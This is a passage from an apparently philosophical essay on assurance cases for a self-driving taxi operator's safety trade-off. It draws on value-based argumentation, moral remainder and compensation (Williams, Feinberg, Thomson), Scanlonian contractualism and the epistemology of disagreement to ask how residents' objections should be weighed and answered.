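Bloomfield and Rushby examined this body of theory and found almost nothing they could use directly. They accept that people often have to reason from inconsistent information. An emergency physician, for example, starts treatment on a provisional diagnosis and changes it as test results arrive. A finished assurance case is different, because someone will rely on it to deploy a system. They will tolerate some gaps in the knowledge it contains but no contradictions. They do not expect to conclude anything from a case with unresolved defeaters, so they do not need a theory of what to conclude while the conflict continues.

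The two fields have had little contact. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of assurance or safety cases in more than 1,000 articles from the journal *Argumentation*. But Yuan and Kelly have applied argument schemes, templates for common kinds of argument, to assurance. The commercial assurance tool Astah GSN also includes work that builds on Carneades, a system for weighing arguments for and against a conclusion.

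The engineers are right about factual doubts. If two experts disagree about whether a taxi's brakes work in the rain, somebody should test the brakes in the rain rather than rank the experts. Bench-Capon's treatment of facts is compatible with this, since no ranking of values can protect an argument from attack by a factual one.

Moral conflicts, however, can remain after the investigation ends. Under the engineers' logic, the operator can then only leave the top claim unsupported or record O3 as if it were false. The value-based graph is more accurate because it shows that P succeeds for audiences who rank total safety above fairness and fails for the rest.

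The engineers could reply that this makes a case too easy to finish, because an operator that may choose the ranking can overrule any rebutting objection. One way to answer them is to put the ranking into the top claim: "The rule is acceptable if total safety matters more than fairness." Such a case contains no contradiction, and even the residents could agree that it is sound. But it does not yet support a decision to run the taxis, because somebody still has to defend the claim that total safety matters more than fairness.

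### Who may choose the ranking?

The formal theories leave this question open. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), a ranking represents the preferences of a particular agent, and ASPIC+ takes the ordering of arguments as given. The operator, its passengers, the residents and the city council may each have a different ranking, and each ranking will produce correct labels.

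Software could make the choice of ranking easier to abuse. Zaninotto and colleagues show that, for all four of their methods, a computer can efficiently check whether any ranking would produce a desired set of labels. They want to use this to discover people's preferences and to explain decisions. An operator could use it to search for a ranking that defeats the objections to its rule. Residents could also use it to find out which ranking the operator's verdict depends on, then ask whether the operator applies that ranking elsewhere. For instance, they could ask whether it would move one injury a year into the district where most of its passengers live if doing so lowered the city's total.

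People can also argue about the ranking itself. Prakken describes a dispute over whether a newspaper may report a cabinet minister's illness. One side appeals to privacy and the other to the public significance of a disease that might affect the minister's work. The first side then argues that privacy has priority in this case because the disease is unlikely to affect that work. The other side can attack this ranking, perhaps by arguing that for so important an office even a small chance of an effect is enough to outweigh privacy.

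The operator could similarly argue that total safety has priority here because the extra risk is one injury a year among 50,000 people. The residents might answer that a small risk still matters when it would be cheap to remove. Both arguments belong in the assurance case so that reviewers can examine the reasoning, which they cannot do if the case only ranks one value above the other.

Whoever attaches values to the arguments has as much influence as whoever ranks them. The operator has attached total safety to P, but total safety counts in favour of the speed cap, which would reduce the city's injuries from 12 a year to 11. The residents can therefore add a second objection, that the rule is not the safest available. This objection appeals to the same value as P, so its attack succeeds for every audience, just as the danger to Carla's life counted against Hal even among people who put life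 first. To defend the rule without the cap, the operator has to appeal to shorter trips instead. It then needs an audience that ranks journey time above both fairness and total safety, which will be much harder to find.

An operator that chooses both the values and their ranking is judging its own case. It would be better for the city council or a regulator to choose them, preferably before anyone has seen the forecast, when it is harder to pick a ranking for the verdict it gives. This matters most for O4, the objection that the operator had no right to decide for the residents. Formally, the operator could make O4's attack fail by attaching self-government to it and ranking total safety higher, but the residents could then object that the operator had no right to choose that ranking for them.

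## What remains of an objection that has been outweighed

Suppose the city council is entitled to choose the ranking of values, ranks shorter trips above the extra injury in the district, and is correct to do so. The operator refuses the speed cap, and O3, the objection to the unfair risk, is outweighed. Many moral philosophers think the residents would still have a claim on the operator. Their arguments start from what decent people feel and do after a hard choice.

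### From a broken promise to a remainder

If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, you may break the promise to prevent a serious accident. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, holds that you still have, and know that you have, a "prima facie duty" to keep it, and that you should make it up to your friend somehow. He meant a fact about the act, which tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it relieves distress. Ross apologised for the term because "prima facie" suggests an appearance that may be an illusion.

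The best-known argument from such cases comes from Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, in an essay of 1965 called "Ethical Consistency". It has four steps:

1. People who are sure that they acted for the best in a moral conflict may still regret what they did not do, or try to make it up to whoever lost by it.
2. This is no fault in them, since decent people do sometimes react in this way.
3. They are responding to the claim that they failed to meet, and not only to something unpleasant that happened.
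4. So that claim still applied to them, although they were right to act on another.

Williams's most extreme example is Agamemnon, who killed his daughter so that his fleet could sail for Troy. Williams thinks it would be glib to call Agamemnon irrational for lying awake at night, even if he was convinced that his duties as a commander came first. Broken promises support the third step better, because nobody would be upset about breaking a promise as such unless they thought that promises mattered. Agamemnon's distress might just be what people naturally feel when they cause pain, whatever their moral views.

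Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Williams had asked Ross much the same question about how a defeated claim can keep any influence. Williams and Ross could both answer that defeat does not change the facts that gave rise to the claim, such as that you made a promise and your friend waited.

Engineers may worry instead about contradictions, which they do not tolerate in a finished assurance case. Suppose the operator ought to keep extra risk out of the district and also ought to keep trips short, but cannot do both. If someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, then the operator ought to do both. But nobody ought to do the impossible, so it is not the case that the operator ought to do both.

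Williams escapes the contradiction by giving up the adding-up principle, which he calls agglomeration. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and "ought" may work the same way. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, replies that this gives up too much. Suppose the law says that Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. Clearly Smith ought to do the alternative service, but in standard logics of obligation that follows only if the two duties can be combined. Beirlaen therefore restricts the principle:

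*If you ought to do A and you ought to do B, then you ought to do both, provided that you can do both.*

With this restriction, an assurance case can state both of the operator's duties without contradicting itself.

Ruth Barcan Marcus went further than Williams in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). As Greenspan (1983) summarizes her view, a doctor with two patients in equal need ought to save each of them, even though he cannot save both. Marcus calls a set of moral rules consistent if people obey all of them in some possible world. The operator's duties pass this test, since with better sensors the taxis might be both quick and safe in the district. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Marcus also argues that guilt can still be appropriate in such conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains how this kind of argument continues. Guilt is appropriate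 whichever patient the doctor saves, and it is appropriate only if he has done wrong, so he does wrong either way.

In a dilemma of that kind, neither duty overrides the other. Here we suppose that the reasons for the rule outweigh O3, so the residents need only Williams's more modest conclusion.

### Why a rejected hypothesis leaves nothing behind

Williams reached that conclusion by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of belief. Suppose you believe that a certain person became a British minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. You then learn that no minister appointed that month was a Conservative. You have to give up one of the beliefs, and once you decide it is false, you no longer hold it. A scientist may regret losing a pet theory, or a father the belief that his son survived a shipwreck, but Williams points out that people regret losing such beliefs because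 they *wanted* them to be true, not merely because they held them.

O1, the doubt about whether the data include enough wheelchair users, is an example. If an audit finds plenty of them, the forecast was never unreliable in that respect. The operator might thank the resident who raised the doubt, but it owes no one amends for rejecting it.

Evidence is often less conclusive than that. An audit might leave a 5% chance that the forecast is badly wrong, and the operator should bear that in mind, because people could get hurt. But setting O1 aside does no harm if the forecast turns out to be right, whereas setting O3 aside results in one serious injury a year in the district even if the operator has made no mistake.

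### The hiker's debt

An argument that starts from feelings is awkward to apply to the operator, which is a company and has no feelings. A second argument starts from debts, which companies do have.

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines that a blizzard catches you in the mountains. You find a cabin locked up for the winter, smash a window and shelter there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. You are surely justified, yet nearly everyone would agree that you owe the owner for what you used and damaged. Feinberg argues that you could hardly have a duty to compensate the owner unless you had infringed one of the owner's rights. Otherwise, the owner might deserve your sympathy or charity, but not compensation.

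The word "infringed" comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, she says that you infringe people's rights if you bring about something they have a right not to have happen, and that you violate their rights if you also act wrongly in doing so. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on your porch while you are away. People who break open the box infringe your rights without violating them, but they must at least offer to pay some of what it cost you.

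Jaffey discusses a real case of this kind, *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), in which a boat stayed moored at somebody else's dock without permission to avoid damage in a storm. The dock was damaged, and its owner was entitled to compensation. This case is closer to the taxis than the cabin is, because nobody's life depended on the mooring. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* examines whether people should also have redress when the state rightly overrides their constitutional rights. Someone whose freedom of speech gives way to a clear and present danger has still lost the ability to exercise that freedom.

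The operator is in a worse position than the hiker, who had nowhere else to go and could not ask the owner, because the operator can ask the residents and they have said no. In one version of Thomson's example, the neighbours telephone you and you refuse. She thinks they may still take the drug if the box and its contents matter little to you, but not if you value them immensely, because your right becomes more stringent the more you value what it protects. By that reasoning, the residents' right against injury is more stringent than most rights over a box, since people value their limbs much more.

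Thomson also allows that you may have a more complex right, that nobody break your box *without reimbursing you*. This right could hold even when the simpler right to be left alone is outweighed, and anyone who broke the box and could not repay you would violate it. The operator could pay for a broken window but may have no way to repay someone who can no longer walk.

### Regret without wrongdoing

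Earl Conee and Terrance McConnell object to the argument from guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that some bad feeling is appropriate after a moral conflict but deny that it has to be guilt. For example, an army medic may have to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic to save the soldier's life. The medic will intensely regret the pain without believing that the operation was wrong. Anyone who insists that guilt is the right feeling is assuming that the person did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

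This is a strong reply to Marcus. It is less effective against Williams, who speaks of regret and does not conclude that the person chose wrongly. A critic could still use it against his third step, since it is also appropriate to regret a fire at a neighbour's house, even though you haven't failed to meet any claim. Defenders can answer that the hiker owes the owner a new window, while you don't owe your neighbour a new roof.

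Simon Blackburn doubts that making it up to people shows even this much. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda will probably encourage Belinda and give her some tips, but out of basic decency, not because she is owed them. Belinda cannot demand the tips, whereas the owner of the cabin can demand payment. Much therefore depends on whether the district's residents are more like Belinda or the owner. Their loss seems closer to the owner's, because Belinda lost a place she had no right to, while the residents lost some of their safety on their own streets, to a business they cannot use.

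Other critics say that the hiker infringes no right, because a full statement of the owner's right would include an exception for emergencies. Feinberg replies by asking why, in that case, the hiker has to pay. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, rejects that reply, denying that infringing a right always creates a special duty to compensate. Suppose a computer glitch sends an email in your name, giving someone permission to do something that turns out to cost you a lot. The recipient acts on it in good faith and infringes your right, but it seems unfair that the recipient alone should bear the cost.

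Some defenders, including Thomson in later work, make an exception for people who infringe a right blamelessly, but Spafford complains that they give no principled reason for it. One possible reason is that the recipient of the email could not have foreseen the harm. *Responsibility and Compensation Rights* considers whether foreseeability should affect what an injured person is owed. Even if it should, the operator could not use this excuse, because it forecast the extra injury itself.

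Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept that decent people feel regret or guilt after acting for the best, but they explain the feeling differently, as a useful habit. People who felt nothing when they broke promises would soon break them for bad reasons. The habit is therefore good to have, even though it sometimes makes people feel bad about an act with nothing wrong in it. This explanation denies the third step, that the feeling responds to a claim that still applies. Williams foresaw a reply of this kind, on which an admirable person is sometimes irrational, and admitted that it "may well be correct". *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a dissertation, rejects the second step instead, arguing that a truly admirable person would not have such feelings.

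Feinberg's defenders can test the consequentialist explanation by supposing that the owner is rich, rarely visits and will never find out who broke the window. Paying would do almost no good, yet most people would think the hiker still owes the money. A consequentialist can say that this conviction is part of the same useful habit, and further examples seem unlikely to settle the matter.

Several critics nevertheless accept that someone who breaks an obligation without doing wrong may still owe something for it, which is the point that matters most to the district. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) grants that the person may owe an explanation, an apology or some compensation. It denies only that this shows the person is in a genuine dilemma.

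### What the operator might owe the district

An explanation would be the easiest thing for the operator to offer. It should give the actual reason for refusing the cap, which is the longer trips, not the injuries avoided elsewhere.

An apology is harder to get right. Williams notes that people who acted for the best would not naturally say "I ought to have done the other", because that suggests they would choose differently next time. The hiker can apologise without implying this, because the storm is over. But the operator will send out its taxis under the same rule tomorrow, and the residents may not think much of an apology for something it intends to keep doing.

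They would have more reason to take it seriously if the operator were looking for a way to stop. Williams thinks that one lesson of a moral conflict may be to avoid getting into another like it, because both claims apply. The operator could try a speed cap only on the streets where most of the injuries happen, or only when children are walking to school. Thomson gives an imagined opponent an argument that makes this search more urgent. What overrides your right to the drug may be the combination of a child's need for it and the lack of any other way to get it. She finds this hard to answer. If it is correct, finding a way to prevent the extra injury with almost no drawbacks would restore the district's claim in full.

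The operator should also revisit its decision. Ross held that nobody can be certain which of two conflicting duties is more pressing, so anyone who acts on such a judgement takes "a moral risk". The balance can change, too. If better route planning cut the delay from three minutes to one, O3 might no longer be outweighed, even though nobody had made a mistake the first time.

### Paying before and paying after

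Compensation can serve two purposes, depending on when the parties agree to it. In the invented figures used earlier, the taxis make a million trips a year, and the operator values the three-minute delay at £1 a trip. Suppose it values a serious injury at £600,000. A surcharge of 60p a trip would raise that sum in a year, or £12 for each of the 50,000 residents. By the operator's own valuations, its passengers would still be better off than with the cap.

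If the residents freely accept a payment before the service starts, they still bear an extra risk, but it is no longer true that they gain nothing. The operator has then eliminated O3 by changing the facts, as it would have done with the speed cap.

However, £12 may not be enough. By the operator's own valuation, it only offsets the risk, which leaves people no better off. A higher payment would not satisfy a resident who objects to putting any price on injuries. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for breaking them. If protecting people from serious injury is one of these, no payment would eliminate O3.

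Compensation after a crash goes to the person who was hurt, who needs it far more than the neighbours need £12 each. But O3 is still true, because the operator put an extra risk on people who gained nothing from it. The operator only acknowledges this by paying. Even if the operator promised in advance to pay for every injury, the payments would at best return people to where they were before.

Thomson would rather not call such payments compensation. She thinks their purpose is to share a burden fairly, so the people who took your drug need only pay enough to leave you no worse off than each of them. Her reasoning assumes that everyone is responsible for saving the child. People who cannot use the taxis can reasonably deny that the service is their project, so an operator may not be able to use her reasoning to justify paying them less than the full cost.

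### Two versions of the assurance case

Outweighing O3 may refute the charge that the rule is impermissible, but if Williams, Feinberg and Thomson are right, the complaint "this rule wrongs us" stays true and gives the operator further duties. The operator's permission to use the rule may even depend on fulfilling them. A hiker who burns the furniture and then refuses to pay has acted wrongly, even though breaking in was right. The top claim should therefore include the duties. It could read, for example, "The rule is acceptable provided that the operator compensates anyone injured in the district, explains why it refused the cap and reconsiders the refusal every year." Engineers can check these conditions much as they check test results. An unpaid compensation claim would be an ordinary defeater, which the operator could eliminate by paying.

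If the critics are right, the case can be simpler, though how much simpler depends on the critic. Critics who build exceptions into rights must state the exception that covers the taxis, and somebody must check that it still applies. Consequentialists would ask the operator to pay, explain and keep looking for a better rule whenever this does enough good. It often will, because injured people need money and the operator needs the residents' trust.

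The difference between the two versions would matter if the operator closed the service without having compensated a resident injured the previous year. On Feinberg's view, the operator would owe the money regardless. A consequentialist would first have to determine whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

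## Reasonable rejection and the weight of actual dissent

The operator's duties to the district after overruling O3 depend on somebody having weighed the reasons and found that O3 was outweighed. Claim (b), that nobody could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the taxis, limits how anyone may do that weighing. The idea of reasonable rejection comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Philosophers call this theory contractualism, a name Scanlon somewhat regrets in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement.

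### Comparing complaints one at a time

The test in the 1998 book compares individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains. To apply it to a principle that permits the current trade-off rule, you would:

1. Find the person with the strongest complaint about living under that principle.
2. Find the strongest complaint that any one person would have about each alternative.
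3. Reject the principle if some alternative gives nobody so strong a complaint.

People may complain only on their own behalf, so a crowd with small complaints cannot pool them. Steuwer (2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example, the transmitter room, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones has had an accident while working in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save Jones is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, while millions of people are watching a World Cup match. The viewers' combined annoyance might exceed Jones's pain. But each viewer would miss only about fifteen minutes of the match, so Jones has by far the strongest complaint, however many people are watching.

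The operator adds up small complaints in the same way when it objects that the speed cap would add 50,000 hours a year to passengers' total travel time. No single passenger would lose that much; someone who takes 500 trips a year (another invented figure) would lose 25 hours, and that is the complaint to compare with the district's.

The test has more trouble if the only alternative is to have no taxis. One resident would then escape a serious injury, but nine people elsewhere would each suffer one. All ten complaints are equally strong, and none of the nine can complain about what happens to the other eight. The same problem arises for a lifeguard who can reach either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Comparing complaints one at a time seems to lead to tossing a coin, which most people find absurd.

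Scanlon now thinks he caused this problem by letting each person compare a complaint with only the strongest one on the other side. If everybody's reasons count, the resident must consider all nine people. One of their reasons balances the resident's and eight remain, so the resident cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets the operator run the service. But those nine people are just as safe with the cap, so the only reasons against the resident's request for it are the passengers' delays.

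This revision seems to make the delays count again, because if nine reasons can add up, perhaps a million short delays can too. Scanlon replies that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that their relevance depends on the relationships between the people involved as well as on how much is at stake. A television company that has led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match should count them when it schedules routine maintenance. Jones's agony releases the company from that obligation, so the viewers have no reasons of this kind left to add up. Likewise, the passengers' delays would count when the operator decides which night to service its fleet. It is less clear whether they count against a risk of injury, because nobody in the district is yet in Jones's position.

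### Before or after the injury

One more person a year will be seriously injured in the district, and nobody knows who. For simplicity, we assume this person is a resident. Before the outcome, or *ex ante*, each of the 50,000 residents faces an extra risk of about 1 in 50,000 a year. After the outcome, or *ex post*, only one resident has a serious injury. The operator's invented valuations, £600,000 for a serious injury and £20 for an hour, allow a rough comparison.

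| When one judges | Strongest complaint about the current rule | Strongest complaint about the speed cap | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | A 1 in 50,000 risk of serious injury: £12 a year | 25 hours of delay: £500 a year | Fails |
| After the outcome | One serious injury: £600,000 | 25 hours of delay: £500 a year | Succeeds |

Before anyone is injured, a passenger who takes more than twelve trips a year has a stronger complaint about the cap than any resident has about the risk. Once a resident has been injured, a passenger would have to take over 600,000 trips a year to have a stronger complaint than that resident. Considering a longer period does not favour either side, because both burdens grow. Over fifty years, a resident's extra risk rises to about 1 in 1,000 and the frequent passenger's delay rises to 1,250 hours.

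*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two standpoints as a dilemma. If people may object after the outcome, most public policy becomes difficult to justify, since nearly every useful activity eventually hurts somebody. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob benefits from cars for years until a driver who is not at fault kills him. Nobody would lose as much from a ban on driving as Bob lost by being killed. But if people may object only to their prospects, it is unclear how contractualism differs from the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

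In his book, Scanlon judged complaints after the outcome. He later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Johann Frick's article *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's argument before attacking it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Someone who cared about only one of the children would choose the second vaccine, and the same reasoning holds for every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for its child. But anyone who judges by outcomes has to choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

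This argument is persuasive for the vaccine, but it does not justify the taxi rule. Someone who cared only about one resident of the district would choose the speed cap, because that resident cannot use the taxis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that routine activities do not break down into individual gambles with the same risk for everyone.

When prospects conflict, Frick compares them person by person. In one case, a trapped miner will die without a costly rescue. The same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because certain death grounds a stronger complaint than an extra 2% risk of it. With 1,000 other miners, the money would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that in such cases contractualism must be supplemented with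 other principles. The method would favor the operator, because each resident's complaint weakens as the risk to them falls, while a passenger's delay is certain.

Rüger objects that judging by prospects gives too much importance to ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people behind it. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, under contractualism you should protect Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and on Rüger's figures every hostage has better prospects if you let the villain shoot at it. With 20 hostages, each would have better prospects if you protected the person in the weak box, although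 each individual's injury would be the same as before. Rüger thinks this is the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

Steuwer proposes that only real chance, not ignorance, should weaken a complaint. Suppose a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but the dust is sure to kill them, so their complaint counts in full. If a roulette wheel picked the victim at random instead, each of forty million Californians could complain only about a 1 in 40 million risk.

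On this view, whether O3 succeeds depends partly on why the taxis injure people. If the extra injuries are pure bad luck, each resident's complaint stays small. But if the taxis are slow to recognise wheelchairs, and the whole extra risk falls on the district's 200 wheelchair users, each of them faces an extra risk of 1 in 200 a year. That is worth £3,000 by the operator's valuation, and O3 succeeds even when judged before anyone is injured. O3 would succeed whenever the whole extra risk fell on fewer than 1,200 people. The operator therefore cannot settle O3 until it has dealt with O1, the objection that the forecast rests on data with few wheelchair users. Frick excuses decision-makers who lack information that would be very expensive to obtain, but data on 200 people in one district should not cost that much.

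The comparison of £12 with £500 also leaves out that the residents get nothing in return for the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology and lives under a flight path. Jeb gains nothing from air travel and might be killed by falling aeroplane debris, so it seems reasonable for him to reject the risk even in advance. One reply is that Jeb's outlook is too unusual to count. The operator cannot say this about the residents, many of whom would presumably like to be able to take a taxi.

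A better reply is that Jeb should consider a broader principle. He benefits from a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even when this imposes small risks on others. The operator can use this argument to defend running taxis at all. It is weaker as a defence of refusing the cap, because a principle that permitted risky activities only with reasonable precautions would preserve most of that freedom. The parties would then have to argue whether a precaution that takes three minutes a trip is reasonable.

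Scanlon also counts people's interest in security, meaning justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways. A principle that lets one company expose each resident to an extra risk of 1 in 50,000 a year lets other companies do the same. Twenty such services would raise the extra risk to 1 in 2,500. Their customers' gains would multiply too, so this does not reverse the comparison, but it is a good answer to anyone who calls the risk too small to matter.

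None of these views is generally accepted, and on the figures in the table, the choice between them determines whether O3 defeats claim (b). An operator making this claim should therefore state when it judges complaints and defend that choice in the case.

### Does "reasonable" already contain the answer?

Some critics think that contractualism is circular or useless. They argue that anyone can reasonably reject a principle that permits wrong acts, so you need to know which acts are wrong before you can apply the test, and by then you no longer need it.

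Contractualists reply that "because it is wrong" is not an admissible reason for rejecting a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the reasons must concern how the principle affects individuals, and that wrongness is determined by comparing those reasons. O3, that it is wrong to put extra risk on people who gain nothing from it, fails this requirement because it already assumes the conclusion that the comparison is meant to reach. A resident could make it admissible by saying, "I am more likely to be hit by a taxi that I cannot use."

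Complaints about unfair treatment need similar rewording. You may object to a principle that distributes burdens by race, even if a random distribution would give you the same burden, because the principle treats your race as a reason to burden you. If the operator kept its service out of the district because its residents are poor, they could object to that reason as well as to the risk.

Scanlon adds that "reasonable" is not in itself a moral word. A person who refuses to believe what the evidence clearly supports is unreasonable, but not immoral for that reason. To act reasonably is to act on sufficient reason, given a certain range of considerations. In contractualism, these considerations are people's personal reasons for wanting or not wanting to live under a principle. Scanlon accepts that giving similar reasons the same importance, whoever has them, is a moral decision, but denies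 that this makes the theory circular.

His revised account of aggregation makes the reply harder to sustain. He says that whether a million short delays are relevant to a decision about injuries is "broadly speaking a moral question". He thinks this is harmless as long as contractualism can supply the answer, but admits that it may not always do so. He also knows of no satisfactory general account of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones. Two people who disagree about whether convenience should ever count against safety could both apply the test carefully and reach the verdicts they began with.

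Another weakness is that some verdicts seem clearer than the comparisons meant to explain them. In one of Derek Parfit's cases, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Nearly everyone thinks that Grey may keep the organ. Scanlon explains this by comparing people's interest in keeping their own organs securely with their interest in being able to demand someone else's, but he concedes that this comparison is less clear than the verdict.

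Circularity is a more limited danger for an assurance case. Scanlon observes that an argument about whether an act is wrong is circular if it relies on an answer to that question. The operator therefore cannot dismiss O3 as unreasonable on the ground that the rule is acceptable, since the case has to establish that. It can instead argue that the speed cap would burden some passenger more than the current rule burdens any resident. The residents can check that argument and perhaps show that the operator has chosen the wrong passenger or misjudged the burden.

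### Who may call an objection unreasonable?

The operator profits if O3 fails, so it is badly placed to decide whether O3 is reasonable. The independent party in PRAISE, such as an ethicist, could stop the operator from treating its own profit as decisive, but would have no power to settle a dispute. Porter and colleagues do not specify who would appoint this person.

Kaas and colleagues, applying PRAISE to the telephone agent Dora, assume that people who reasonably reject a system are not merely seeking their own advantage, but must also want a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reject. An operator could misuse this condition to dismiss a resident who "only wants a quiet street". The resident may be selfish and still have a good reason to object, such as the risk of being hit by a taxi. Scanlon's book avoids this problem by relying on generic reasons, which people have because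 of their situation. An assessor should therefore ask what anyone living in the district would have reason to want, and ignore the character of the person who complained.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) suggests another way to limit whose objections count. Estlund argues that nobody has legitimate authority over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Objections from unqualified points of view, such as crazy or vicious ones, do not defeat the justification. He also calls it a fallacy to infer that experts should rule because they know better, since other people may have qualified grounds for refusing to defer to them.

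Estlund is writing about political authority rather than taxi companies, but his warning still applies to O4, the objection that the operator had no right to decide for the residents. An ethicist might correctly judge O3 unreasonable and still have no right to settle the matter for the residents.

The restriction to qualified points of view also raises the question of who is qualified. In an earlier article, "The Insularity of the Reasonable" (1998), Estlund requires qualified people to accept the criterion that picks them out. Many groups could meet this condition, even a sect whose members recognise only one another. He therefore concludes that the criterion must also be true. An operator's engineers might form such a group if they listened only to people trained in risk assessment. Their agreement would not show that they were entitled to exclude the residents.

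Gerald Gaus comes close to letting everyone judge moral rules by their own standards. He holds that each citizen must have sufficient reason, by those standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule. Scanlon objects that a single person who thought the needy undeserving could then block any duty to help them. A single passenger who didn't care about the district could likewise block a duty to slow down there.

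The operator and the residents could instead choose an assessor together and agree in advance on what counts as a reasonable objection. If they cannot, the statement that O3 is unreasonable is another claim the operator has to support. O3 remains open until the operator identifies the alternative it considered, the person who would be worse off under that alternative, and the standpoint from which it compared the complaints.

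### Informed disagreement as evidence

A single resident cannot defeat claim (b) merely by refusing to accept the rule, but a refusal may still be evidence. Suppose forty residents study the case, accept all its figures, understand its arguments and still conclude that the rule is unacceptable. The operator has already considered their reasons. Does their disagreement give it a further reason for doubt?

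In "Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News" (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who mentally calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident in their answer. Adam Elga argues in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) that you should give the opinion of an epistemic peer, somebody as likely as you to be right, the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could infer from a series of disagreements, without checking any answers, that you were the better judge.

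Sarah McGrath extends the argument to ethics in "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise" (2008). If other people deny your moral belief, and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are, your belief is not knowledge. McGrath thinks that many of our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions fail to be knowledge for this reason. The same may be true of the operator's belief that nobody could reasonably reject its rule.

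Elga denies that people must give up their views on every controversial subject. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither has to regard the other as a peer on these matters. This argument would not help the operator much, because the residents probably agree with its engineers about most questions of safety and fairness and disagree about one rule in one district.

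David Enoch criticises the equal-weight view more directly in "Not Just a Truthometer" (2010). He argues that you cannot treat yourself as one measuring instrument among others, because you have to use your own judgement to decide how reliable everyone is. If someone you considered a peer reaches a conclusion that seems clearly false to you, that is some reason to think them less reliable than you had supposed. Enoch accepts that disagreement should often lower your confidence, but denies that you must always give both opinions equal weight.

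Enoch's argument may entitle the operator's engineers to remain fairly confident, but it is less useful in an assurance case, which the operator writes for regulators and other reviewers who have not yet made up their minds. To them, the engineers and the residents are two groups of informed people who have weighed the same reasons and reached opposite conclusions. The operator cannot ask reviewers to trust its judgement more than the residents' merely because the judgement is its own.

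For these readers, informed dissent is mainly an undercutting defeater. The operator argues that it compared the complaints carefully and found the residents' too weak, and infers that nobody could reasonably reject the rule. Dissent doesn't contradict the premise, since the operator may have been careful, but it weakens the inference by showing that careful people reach different answers. It also has some rebutting force, because an informed refusal suggests that there are good grounds for refusing. If the case included the premise that informed people agree, dissent would undermine that premise. Dissent would be a rebutting defeater for claim (c), that the affected people agreed to the rule.

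The operator should avoid counting the residents' reasons twice. Those reasons are already in the case as O3, and the dissent adds only a doubt about whether the operator has weighed O3 correctly. No one can eliminate the dissent as a defeater by showing it to be false, because the residents really do disagree. The operator can still show that the dissent has little bearing on the claim, for example because the residents misread the forecast. Pointing out that the residents have something to gain is not enough to show this, since the operator does too.

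Dissent becomes more significant when it persists after the objectors have heard new arguments. A resident who still objects after seeing a corrected forecast is probably not objecting because of the error in the original. But somebody who repeats the same objection at five meetings, without hearing anything new, adds no evidence after the first. Persistence can also be a sign of stubbornness, so a reviewer should ask whether the objector can say what would count as a good answer.

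A thousand objectors do not make the injured resident's complaint any stronger, but they can make it more likely that the operator has misjudged it, provided that they formed their opinions independently. Suppose each resident judges such questions correctly 60% of the time, so that an objection is one and a half times as likely if the rule is unacceptable as if it is acceptable. Ten independent objectors would then move a reviewer from even odds to about 58 to 1 that the rule is unacceptable. If all ten had simply trusted the same leaflet, the odds would move only to 3 to 2. Ten equally reliable, independent supporters would cancel out ten independent objectors.

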